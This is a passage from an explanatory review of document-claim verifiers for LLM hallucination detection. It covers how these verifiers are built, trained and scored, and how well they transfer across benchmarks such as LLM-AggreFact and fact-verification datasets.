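# Hallucination detection by checking claims against documents: how well verifiers generalise across benchmarks

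## What is a document-claim verifier, and how is it scored?

A document-claim verifier is a model that takes a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. The claim usually comes from a large language model (LLM). The grounding document is the text the claim should be based on, such as an article the LLM summarised, a passage a search engine returned or a page the answer cites. LLMs write fluent sentences that their sources do not support, and checking them by hand is slow and expensive. Human checking cost about $4 per biography in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a study of LLM-written biographies. Developers therefore use verifiers to compare LLMs and filter out bad answers. They train and test verifiers on a limited number of human-labelled datasets, so it is unclear how well a verifier works on texts unlike those in the datasets.

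### Support and truth

"Hallucination" usually means a statement that its source does not support. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence, but later authors extended it to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two meanings conflict. An LLM receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The LLM answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies question answering without a supplied source might not, because it is true. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes using "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge and "hallucination" for inconsistency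 with the LLM's input or training data.

A verifier tests only whether a claim agrees with one supplied text. In *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that put eleven datasets into a single format, a text counts as consistent only if all its factual information agrees with the grounding text, regardless of real-world facts. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turn the same idea into a test for human annotators in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Annotators judge whether an ordinary reader, given a source P and a statement s, would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The researchers leave the quality of the source to other measures.

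A true claim can fail this test. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly put the election in 2016, but Maynez and colleagues count the year as a hallucination because the article never gives it.

A false claim can also pass. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation if the cited document is mistaken. Min and colleagues found a case in which PerplexityAI, a search-based system, repeated a mistaken sentence from Wikipedia. The sentence credited the film *Kick* with bringing the producer Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director, while a table in Wikipedia listed only one. A verifier given only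 that sentence as its document would be right to accept the claim.

Unsupported and false claims overlapped heavily in early summarisation systems. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the details the models added from outside the document were wrong. Models with more pretraining added correct details more often, so the overlap probably shrinks as LLMs learn more facts.

The verifier's task leaves out two further distinctions. Maynez and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. Verifiers normally have only two labels, supported and unsupported, so contradicted claims and unmentioned claims both count as unsupported. A verifier also doesn't test whether the LLM used the document. In an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the LLM appeared to have attached up to 57% of citations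 to answers it already had, though such citations can still support their claims.

### From a response to a verdict

Several kinds of system use the same check. In summarisation, the document is fixed in advance. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches for documents, and the LLM writes its answer from them. In post-hoc grounding, the LLM answers from memory and the system searches for evidence afterwards, so an "unsupported" verdict may mean only that the search missed the right page. *MiniCheck* (2024) treats checking in all three settings as the same task. The paper introduced a family of small verifiers and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten human-labelled datasets at its first release and now has eleven.

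A full pipeline begins by splitting the response into claims. Min and colleagues split biographies into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) observe in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that the splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim per state, and further splitting eventually produces "California exists".

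Splitting a sentence into small claims can also remove its qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The claim that France has 64.5 million people omits both the date and the exclusion. If the claim includes them but the year is wrong, the whole claim counts as unsupported even though the population figure is correct. The TriQua system stores the core statement and each qualifier as separate units and marks each one.

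The next step, decontextualisation, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the two steps as complementary, because splitting breaks a sentence into parts and decontextualisation adds information to them. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". The checkable version names Harrison and the album, *Wonderwall Music*. The source gives only Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, so the reader has to work out his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the claim as supported, so a claim need not appear in the document word for word.

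A claim can look complete even when it lacks important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the system would then reject the claim even though the original sentence was accurate. They propose to count context as missing only if adding it would change the verdict. Gross failures at this stage seem uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims extracted by an LLM. One misreported the original response, and 13 (3.2%) could not stand alone.

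It is less clear that either step helps the verifier itself. *MiniCheck* tests verifiers on LLM-AggreFact with and without them and reports mean balanced accuracy (the average of a verifier's success rates on supported and on unsupported claims). Splitting sentences into atomic facts moved GPT-4 from 75.3% to 75.6% and lowered the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%, while making verification two to four times as expensive. Decontextualisation left GPT-4 at 75.3%, likely in part because the document and the claim already share a context from which the model can infer whom "he" refers to. A search engine that receives only the claim lacks that context, and *MiniCheck* still recommends decontextualisation when the claim is used to retrieve documents.

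The system then pairs each claim with its documents and cuts long documents into chunks, because many verifiers can read only a limited length of text. AlignScore uses chunks of roughly 350 tokens, or words, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). The largest model in the original MiniCheck paper uses chunks of 500. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) cuts each document five times over, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, and so compares each claim with at most 31 pieces of varying length.

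The verifier scores every pair of chunk and claim. Many designs borrow from natural language inference (NLI), the task of recognising entailment, the relation in which a reader of one text would conclude that another is true. An NLI model typically gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. A verifier needs only one number, a support score, and a threshold above which it calls the claim supported. The usual threshold is 0.5. For a document D and a claim c, the verdict is

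M(D, c) = 1 if the score is above the threshold (supported), and 0 otherwise (unsupported).

If D consists of chunks D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ, the verdict for the whole document is the maximum over the chunks:

M(D, c) = max { M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), …, M(Dₖ, c) }.

A claim therefore counts as supported if any one chunk supports it, whether the chunks come from one document or several. Because all the evidence must be in one chunk, the verifier may wrongly reject a claim that draws on distant passages.

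*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. An NLI model given the whole document and the whole summary at once put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Scoring each summary sentence against each document sentence, and keeping the highest score for each summary sentence, gave 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which makes the unsupported sentence easy to spot. But the paper's method then averages the three scores, and the result, 0.67, would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

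A stricter rule avoids this: a response is supported only if every claim in it is, and a claim only if the document backs everything in it. *MiniCheck* illustrates the rule with an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. Another, Trippler, accepts the excuse about weather but insists that labour is within the airlines' control. An LLM summarised the exchange in one sentence, saying that some airlines call both factors uncontrollable and that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts:

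1. Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
2. Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts dispute this about weather.
4. Experts dispute this about labour problems.

The interview supports three of the four facts. It doesn't support the third, because Trippler concedes the point about weather, and that one unsupported fact makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. To catch the error, a verifier has to separate two disagreements that the summary merges, and also combine remarks by two speakers. Results under this all-or-nothing rule are not comparable with those from *FActScore*, which measures the percentage of atomic facts that the source supports and would give the same sentence 75%.

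### Measuring a verifier

Testing a verifier requires claims that people have already labelled. In all the scores below, "supported" is the positive class, so a true positive is a supported claim that the verifier accepts and a true negative is an unsupported claim that it rejects. Some authors, such as Oukelmoun and colleagues, instead treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, so what they call recall is the true-negative rate here.

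Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 80 are supported. The counts are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 68 (true positives, TP) | 12 (false negatives, FN) | 80 |
| Unsupported claims | 6 (false positives, FP) | 14 (true negatives, TN) | 20 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

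- TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 68 / 80 = 85%
- TNR = TN / (TN + FP) = 14 / 20 = 70%
- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = 77.5%

Plain accuracy would be 82%, but a verifier that accepted every claim would reach 80% on the same data, with a balanced accuracy of only 50%. LLM-AggreFact ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, averaged over its datasets. A second verifier with a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 85% would also have a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, although it would reject twice as many supported claims and accept half as many unsupported ones. Because balanced accuracy can hide such differences, Godbole and Jia (2025) recommend reporting the error rates separately in *Verify with Caution*.

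Macro F1 is the other common score. F1 combines precision (how often the verifier is right when it assigns a label) with recall (how many of the claims with that label it finds). Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels:

- F1 for supported = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 136 / 154 = 88.3%
- F1 for unsupported = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 28 / 46 = 60.9%
- Macro F1 = (88.3% + 60.9%) / 2 = 74.6%

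Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 changes with the proportion of unsupported claims even if TPR and TNR stay the same.

All of these scores depend on the threshold. Some studies tune it separately for each dataset on labelled examples, which makes the test easier than real use, where text from a new source comes without labels. *TRUE* instead reports the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC). The curve plots TPR against the false-positive rate, which is 1 − TNR, at every threshold. The area under it measures how well the verifier's scores rank supported claims above unsupported ones, so a high value does not guarantee that 0.5 is a good threshold.

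### What generalisation can mean

Transfer is a verifier's performance on a dataset that its developers neither trained nor tuned it on. The new dataset may cover a different domain, such as medicine when the verifier was developed on news. Its claims may come from a newer LLM that makes different mistakes. The task may also differ, as when a verifier built for summaries has to check cited answers. The annotators may have followed different labelling rules. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a verifier against human judgments whenever the domain or the generating system is new.

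Statisticians sort such changes by what moves. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out three cases, which carry over to verifiers if x stands for a document and claim together and y for the label:

- In covariate shift the texts change, so p(x) differs, but p(y | x) stays fixed: a given pair would still receive the same label.
- In label shift the mix of labels changes, so p(y) differs, while the texts within each label, p(x | y), look as they did before.
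- In concept shift the meaning of the labels changes, so p(y | x) differs and the same pair can receive a different label.

The names are not uniform. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for the case in which the labels change their meaning.

Concept shift is easy to overlook because a benchmark converts every dataset to the same two labels. *TRUE* includes a dataset of paraphrases and treats "paraphrase" as "consistent". But a source can fully support a sentence that repeats only half of it, even though that sentence is not a paraphrase. *MiniCheck* leaves the *FActScore* biographies out of LLM-AggreFact for a related reason. The annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a verifier would receive, in which case some labels record whether a different document supports the claim.

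Real datasets usually differ in more than one of these ways. In the test data of LLM-AggreFact's first release, one set pairs news articles with whole summaries that average 58 words, and 10% of the summaries are unsupported. Another set pairs short Wikipedia passages with single reasoning steps that average 11 words, and 77% of the steps are unsupported. This second set also counts partly supported claims as unsupported. If a verifier does well on one set and badly on the other, we can't tell from the scores alone which of these differences is responsible.

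## How are verifiers built and trained?

Developers of a verifier choose how it compares a claim with a document and which examples to train it on. Both choices depend on assumptions about the texts and errors it will have to handle, and evaluating it on a new dataset tests those assumptions. The earliest verifiers used fixed rules to combine the outputs of models trained for other tasks. Newer ones are trained on examples that an LLM writes for this purpose, or are LLMs themselves.

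### Models borrowed from other tasks

SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence NLI method of Laban and colleagues, comes in two versions. SummaC-ZS keeps only the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, while SummaC-CV uses a small trained layer to combine all of the sentence's scores into one number. By default, both compare a summary sentence with one document sentence at a time. *MiniCheck* used paragraphs instead when running SummaC on LLM-AggreFact, because most claims in that benchmark draw on several sentences. This made SummaC both more accurate and faster.

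QAFactEval (2022) picks phrases out of a claim, writes a question that each phrase answers, and then answers the same questions from the document. Suppose a summary says that a council approved its budget in March, and the question is "When did the council approve its budget?" If the document's answer is "April", the two answers don't match and the score falls. Separate models handle the steps, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in total. The method is suited to catching wrong names, dates and amounts. It is probably weaker on errors that no single phrase contains, such as when a summary turns "after" into "because of".

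AlignScore (2023) is a 355-million-parameter model trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and summarisation. It learns from all of them to judge how well one text aligns with another, then scores a claim against chunks of the document, much as SummaC-ZS does. Training on many kinds of text pair should help the model handle new kinds. On LLM-AggreFact, AlignScore averaged 70.4% balanced accuracy. T5-NLI-Mixed, which is about thirty times larger but was trained only on 1.7 million NLI examples, averaged 61.0%, so its size did not make up for less suitable training data.

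### How MiniCheck makes its training examples

Standard NLI datasets contain few claims as complex as the ones LLMs write. Human labels for real LLM errors are hard to collect in bulk, so developers mostly save them for testing. MiniCheck therefore uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways, one starting from claims and the other from documents.

The claim-to-document method starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia. To give an invented example, a claim might be "The Marlow Bridge, which opened in 1931, is the longest bridge in Tarn County."

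1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. Fact A is that the bridge opened in 1931, and fact B is that it is the longest in the county.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only jointly. For A, these could be "Work on the Marlow Bridge began in 1928" and "The Marlow Bridge opened three years after work began". For B, they could be "The Marlow Bridge is 640 metres long" and "Every other bridge in Tarn County is shorter than 500 metres".
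3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words but never states the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from only three of the sentences. Without the sentence about the three years, a reader can't tell when the bridge opened, so the claim is now unsupported.
5. The developers pair each document with the whole claim and with every smaller claim that its facts can form.

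| Document | Whole claim | Fact A alone | Fact B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | supported | supported | supported |
| Three-year sentence missing | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| 500-metre sentence missing | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Removing each of the four sentences in turn gives four reduced documents. Pairing these and the full document with three claims (the whole claim and its two facts) gives up to 15 training examples, of which seven are supported and eight unsupported. The whole claim and each fact appear with both labels, so a model can't learn to judge from the wording of the claim alone and has to check every fact against the document.

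After a sentence is removed, the remaining text may still support the claim. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the fact follows from the other sentence in its pair combined with the claim's other facts. If it does, the developers discard the reduced document because it still supports the claim. They discarded 53% of the reduced documents for this reason. GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes on this short question than when it compares a claim with a whole document, so the labels are better than if the developers had asked it to make that comparison.

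The document-to-claim method starts from about 300 news articles, so that the verifier also sees documents written by people. The developers cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. They assume this summary is accurate, since LLMs rarely make mistakes when summarising such short texts. They then split the summary into facts, delete one sentence of the chunk at a time, and have GPT-4 decide which facts the shortened chunk still supports. For example, one sentence of a chunk might report that a storm closed a port, and another that the port reopened on Friday. Without the second sentence, the chunk still supports the closure, but no longer supports the reopening or a claim that combines both facts.

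The developers also pair each summary sentence with the other two chunks of its article. News articles often repeat their main points, so another chunk may support part or all of the sentence in different words. These pairs are harder because the chunk is on the right subject but isn't the text that GPT-4 summarised. About 65% of the document-to-claim examples are unsupported, compared with 42% of the claim-to-document ones.

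Each of the two methods supplied 7,000 synthetic examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset for which people wrote examples meant to fool existing models. They used only examples that had fooled the models, and adding more of ANLI did not help. They trained two of the three original MiniCheck models on all 35,000 examples. For the third, they trained AlignScore further on just the 14,000 synthetic examples, which raised its average on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4% to 72.7%.

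ANLI has three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. MiniCheck's developers merged the last two into "unsupported", because in both cases the document doesn't support the claim. They add that contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact. As a result of the merger, users can't tell from the verifier's output whether the document contradicts a claim or never mentions its subject.

Many of the synthetic labels are debatable. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed ones for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. Individual annotators did only somewhat better, at 85% and 88%. In one disputed case, the claim says a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, while the document only says they lived there after the wedding. A reader might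 reasonably assume they married there.

The synthetic examples still made a large difference. MiniCheck-FT5, the largest of the original models, averaged 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, while a version trained only on the ANLI examples averaged 59.9%. When the researchers tuned a threshold for each dataset, the averages were 75.1% and 69.1%, so the gap shrank from 14.8 points to 6. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from scores falling on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. This matters for transfer, where users usually can't tune the threshold.

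How the developers made the training examples also mattered. For comparison, they had GPT-4 write supporting and unsupporting documents directly, without the intermediate steps, and separately had it insert errors into correct summary sentences. Models trained on these simpler examples did badly on held-out examples from the full methods, in one case worse than chance. This comparison favours the full methods, because the test examples came from them. In a fairer test, models trained on examples from one full method were scored on examples from the other, and each beat all the older verifiers tested.

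MiniCheck's recipe makes several assumptions about the texts and errors it will meet:

- **Short English documents.** The synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words and none reaches 500, while MiniCheck-FT5 reads chunks of 500 words in use.
- **Missing evidence.** Both methods make unsupported pairs mainly by taking evidence away. The resulting claims go beyond the document but seldom contradict it, so the model has to learn about contradictions largely from ANLI.
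- **Evidence in one place.** Every training claim has a single short document, so the model gets no practice in combining distant passages or several sources.
- **GPT-4's idea of support.** GPT-4 decides most of the labels, and a dataset whose annotators allow more or less inference will disagree with it.

### Other kinds of synthetic data

Older synthetic datasets planted errors in the claim, for example by swapping names or negating sentences. *MiniCheck* argues that such errors imitate the mistakes of early summarisation models, so a verifier trained on them may miss the new kinds of mistake that LLMs make. It instead changes the document so that it lacks information needed to support the claim.

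*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) also uses planted errors, but of more types. An LLM alters correct claims in nine ways, such as swapping two people, turning a forecast into a fact, reversing cause and effect, or adding an invented detail. It records what it changed, so the verifier can learn to quote the evidence, name the type of error and correct it. The error types come from an earlier typology that Bai and colleagues say covers about 99% of hallucinations. Even if it does, a planted error may be easier to spot than one of the same type that an LLM makes by accident.

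Their results give some reason for this worry, because their best verifier's advantage over LLMs almost disappeared on errors they hadn't planted themselves. On a benchmark of their own planted errors, the verifier reached 92.3% balanced accuracy, while the best LLM they tested, GPT-4o, reached 64.7%. On FRANK, a dataset of real errors made by summarisation systems, the verifier scored 77.2% and the best LLM 77.1%. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the first requires identifying the exact type of error and the second only requires choosing between two labels.

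Bai and colleagues describe FactCG, another recent verifier, as adding knowledge graphs to synthetic data. A knowledge graph is a network of people, places and things in which each link represents a relation, such as "was born in", so a path through it connects several facts. Bespoke Labs used Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight LLM, to generate training data for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to the original MiniCheck models. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a post by the maintainers of LLM-AggreFact, attributes the model's success to the company's data selection. The selection process is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how closely the data resemble the texts they want to verify.

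### Prompted language models

A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general LLM to judge whether the document supports the claim. Without a verification dataset, the LLM isn't limited to detecting one kind of error. Its verdicts depend on how the prompt defines support and on how much inference the LLM allows when the prompt doesn't specify this.

The main drawback of using GPT-4 as a verifier in 2024 was cost. Checking the 13,000 test claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5, and their average accuracy was nearly the same. Because a long answer contains dozens of claims, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimates that verifying one with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

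Checking several claims in one request can save money. *MiniCheck* gave GPT-4 a transcript and a whole summary and asked for a verdict on every sentence. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 72.3% on interviews and 79.7% on council meetings, compared with 71.4% and 79.9% when it judged one sentence at a time. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. Checking claims together saves little when the system retrieves separate documents for each one.

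### Does it help to split or rewrite claims?

*MiniCheck* tested eight verifiers on claims split into atomic facts and, separately, on claims rewritten to stand alone. A split claim counted as supported only if the verifier accepted all its facts. The table gives the change in mean balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

| Verifier | After splitting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
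| SummaC-ZS | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| SummaC-CV | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| QAFactEval | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| AlignScore | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA (AlignScore with further training) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

Splitting claims into separate facts brought no consistent gain despite the extra computation. This is probably because the verifier misses fewer unsupported facts when it checks each one alone, but rejects more supported claims because each must pass several checks. If a verifier accepts each supported fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts a supported claim with four facts only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

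Splitting also has larger effects on some single datasets than the averages show. It raised GPT-4 from 67.6% to 73.2% on ClaimVerify, which contains cited answers from search engines, but lowered it from 80.4% to 77.6% on WiCE, which contains claims from Wikipedia. Testing splitting on one dataset may therefore not predict its effect on another. Checking the facts separately also shows which part of a sentence failed, a benefit that balanced accuracy doesn't measure. This is useful with MiniCheck, which returns one score without an explanation.

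Rewriting claims didn't raise any verifier's average score, although GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. The researchers think rewriting may become more necessary as LLMs write more complex answers whose sentences depend on one another.

### Small reasoning verifiers

Some recent verifiers write out their reasoning before they decide. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained one with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a bank or law firm to run on its own computers. It returns a verdict and a justification that cites the document. ClearCheck can also reason before it answers.

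To build HalluGuard's training data, Bergeron and colleagues started with 250,000 English web pages and removed those that were unsafe, broken or repetitive, which left 86,024. Llama-3.3-70B, a general LLM, then rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, because the researchers wanted the verifier to work on reports and dialogues as well as web text. The same LLM wrote one claim per page. Half of the claims are supported by the page, a quarter contradict it, and a quarter add something it doesn't mention. Like MiniCheck's developers, they merge the last two groups into one label, but HalluGuard's data contain far more deliberate contradictions than MiniCheck's.

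The next step teaches the verifier to reason. Two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, each judge every claim and explain their verdict. The researchers pair the two answers, treating the large model's as good and the small model's as bad. They drop a pair if the large model's verdict differs from the label, or if either of two other LLMs rates the small model's answer higher. This leaves 75,360 pairs. They then use odds ratio preference optimization to make the verifier more likely to produce the good answers and less likely to produce the bad ones.

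This recipe needs no hand labelling, but the verifier inherits the judgement of the LLMs. The filters remove wrong labels, but they also remove claims on which the LLMs disagree, and some of those are probably the difficult cases that would be most useful in training. The bad answers may also be too easy to reject, since the small model that supplied them scored only 35% on LLM-AggreFact, well below chance. Training still raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 73.8% to 75.7% on that benchmark, compared with 77.6% for the large Qwen3 model that supplied the good answers.

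### Decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a group of products called decision models. A decision model reads text as an LLM does but returns numbers instead of writing an answer. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes its three types of question. A yes/no question returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true, a choice question returns a probability for each option on a list, and a score question returns a position on a scale. To use Jev as a verifier, a developer supplies the document and asks whether it supports the claim. A choice question could also offer "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as separate options, a distinction that MiniCheck drops.

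*Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) shows how to imitate this behaviour with an ordinary LLM. An LLM normally runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. If the developer blocks every token except the permitted options, a single run gives a probability for each option. MiniCheck-FT5 already works similarly. It answers "1" or "0", and its score is the probability of "1". A decision model extends the idea to any question the user can put as a choice between fixed options. Within days of Jev's release, other developers had built imitations on open-weight LLMs.

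The difficult part is making the probabilities reliable. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) lists the goals of a good design. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are supported. The order of the options and the presence of other questions should not affect the result, and the model should be able to answer that no option fits. Blocking tokens alone achieves none of this. Tahir points out that without further training, the score probably reflects the model's confidence in the next token, which can differ from the chance that the answer is correct.

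Researchers have tried decision models on document-claim pairs. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 78.6% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, and *GauntletScore* (2026) builds a fact-checking system in which decision models read the documents. *GauntletScore* also discusses *Jev-as-a-Judge*, a study by Do Rosario and Atef in which a decision model passed a claim to a stronger LLM only when it was unsure. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the savings depended on how many claims were passed on, and the confidence scores contributed little. The decision model and the LLM were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

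Decision models are cheap (Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens at its release), but they give no reasons. Willison observes that an LLM can at least offer a justification, even if an unreliable one, while a user of Jev sees only a number and has to find the model's biases by experiment. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed that people were using the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suited their task, and they recommend tuning it. For a verifier, tuning still requires labelled claims from the new domain.

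## Does a verifier trained on one dataset work on another?

A verifier trained on one dataset usually works less well on another. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of the improvement from training, and in a few tests a verifier did better when trained on a different dataset than on the one it was tested on. Researchers measure this by training a model on dataset A and testing it on dataset B. A low score may only mean that B is hard, so it is useful to compare it with the scores on B of a model trained on B and of the original model before it was trained on A.

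### From entailment data to language-model output

T5-NLI-Mixed and FT5-ANLI-L, both trained on NLI data, did badly when *MiniCheck* tested them on LLM-AggreFact. T5-NLI-Mixed averaged 61.0% balanced accuracy, and FT5-ANLI-L, which has 770 million parameters and was trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, averaged 61.4%.

Scores differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. T5-NLI-Mixed scored 87.2% on REVEAL, which pairs short reasoning steps with short Wikipedia passages, slightly above MiniCheck-FT5's 86.2%. But T5-NLI-Mixed scored only 52.3%, barely above chance, on summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset. REVEAL's short pairs are probably more like the NLI examples the model was trained on.

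FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5 start from the same pretrained model, so their scores are a fair way to compare training data. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained on about a fifth as many examples, including the 14,000 synthetic ones, and averaged 74.7%.

Training AlignScore on additional synthetic examples raised its average from 70.4% to 72.7%, though they increased its number of training examples by only 0.3%. It had already learned from millions of text pairs, so more data of the same kind would probably have changed little. The gain therefore suggests that AlignScore lacked examples of the right kind.

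However, the gain varied across datasets. Balanced accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.7% on summaries of CNN articles and from 69.6% to 77.4% on ClaimVerify, but fell by at most one percentage point on four of the ten datasets. As with MiniCheck-FT5, part of the CNN gain may come from scores moving to the correct side of the 0.5 threshold.

### Training on each dataset in turn

Research on fact verification, an older and closely related task, has tested transfer between datasets more fully. Its datasets pair a claim with evidence and normally use three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) trained RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, separately on each of eight such datasets and tested each resulting model on the other seven.

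The table shows macro F1 (%) for five of the eight datasets, with bold figures for models tested on the dataset they were trained on. In FEVER, crowd workers altered Wikipedia sentences to make claims. VitaminC pairs each claim with nearly identical passages, only some of which support it. Of the other three datasets, one contains real claims about climate, another contains scientific claims written by experts, and the third contains health claims.

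| Trained on | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | **89.3** | 62.1 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| VitaminC | 65.3 | **86.8** | 44.4 | 50.6 | 22.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.5 | 20.3 | **62.5** | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| SciFact | 24.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 | **54.3** | 4.5 |
| PubHealth | 34.4 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 42.0 | **72.1** |

Averaged over all eight datasets, even verifiers trained on the best outside dataset scored about a fifth lower than those trained on the target's own training set. On SciFact, however, the verifier trained on FEVER beat the one trained on SciFact itself. The SciFact verifier was easier to beat because it had only 868 training examples, against FEVER's 145,327.

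Transfer in the opposite direction failed. The model trained on SciFact scored 24.5% on FEVER, where always answering "supported" would score about 23%. Good transfer from one dataset to another therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer in the other direction.

To find out how much of this was due to dataset size, Pan and colleagues repeated the test with 800 training examples from each dataset. The FEVER model's score on SciFact fell from 56.2% to 19.6%, and no model scored above 30.5% on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Eight hundred examples are probably too few for RoBERTa-large to learn how to compare a claim with evidence at all. AlignScore had already learned this, which would explain why a small amount of suitable data was enough for it and why the type of example mattered more.

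The length of the evidence also affects how well a verifier transfers. FEVER comes in two versions with the same claims, one with selected sentences as evidence and one with whole paragraphs. A model trained on the sentence version scored 55.6% on the paragraph version, 30 points below the model trained on paragraphs. But on SciFact, the model trained on sentences scored 56.2%, compared with 28.1% for the model trained on paragraphs. Evidence without irrelevant text may make it easier for a model to learn when evidence supports a claim.

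Some of the difficulty comes from having three labels. When the researchers removed the claims with too little evidence, the FEVER model scored 87.4% on SciFact and 58.3% on PubHealth. They explain that models struggle to tell refuted claims from those with too little evidence. A document-claim verifier has only two labels, so it doesn't have to make this distinction. But it does have to recognise when a document doesn't mention something, and the two-label test leaves out those cases.

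A few labelled examples from the target dataset can recover much of the loss. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the FEVER model on 150 SciFact examples, which raised its SciFact score to 76.4%. Training on those 150 examples alone gave 33.4%. Fine-tuning the FEVER model in the same way for PubHealth raised the score only to 40.9%, far below the 72.1% from training on the full PubHealth training set.

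For PubHealth, training on claims generated from the dataset's own evidence worked better. It raised the score from 21.6% to 69.8% without any hand-labelled PubHealth claims, even though about 30% of the generated claims didn't match their intended labels. PubHealth's original training data contain very few claims with too little evidence, which probably explains why the balanced generated set helped so much.

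### Training on a mixture

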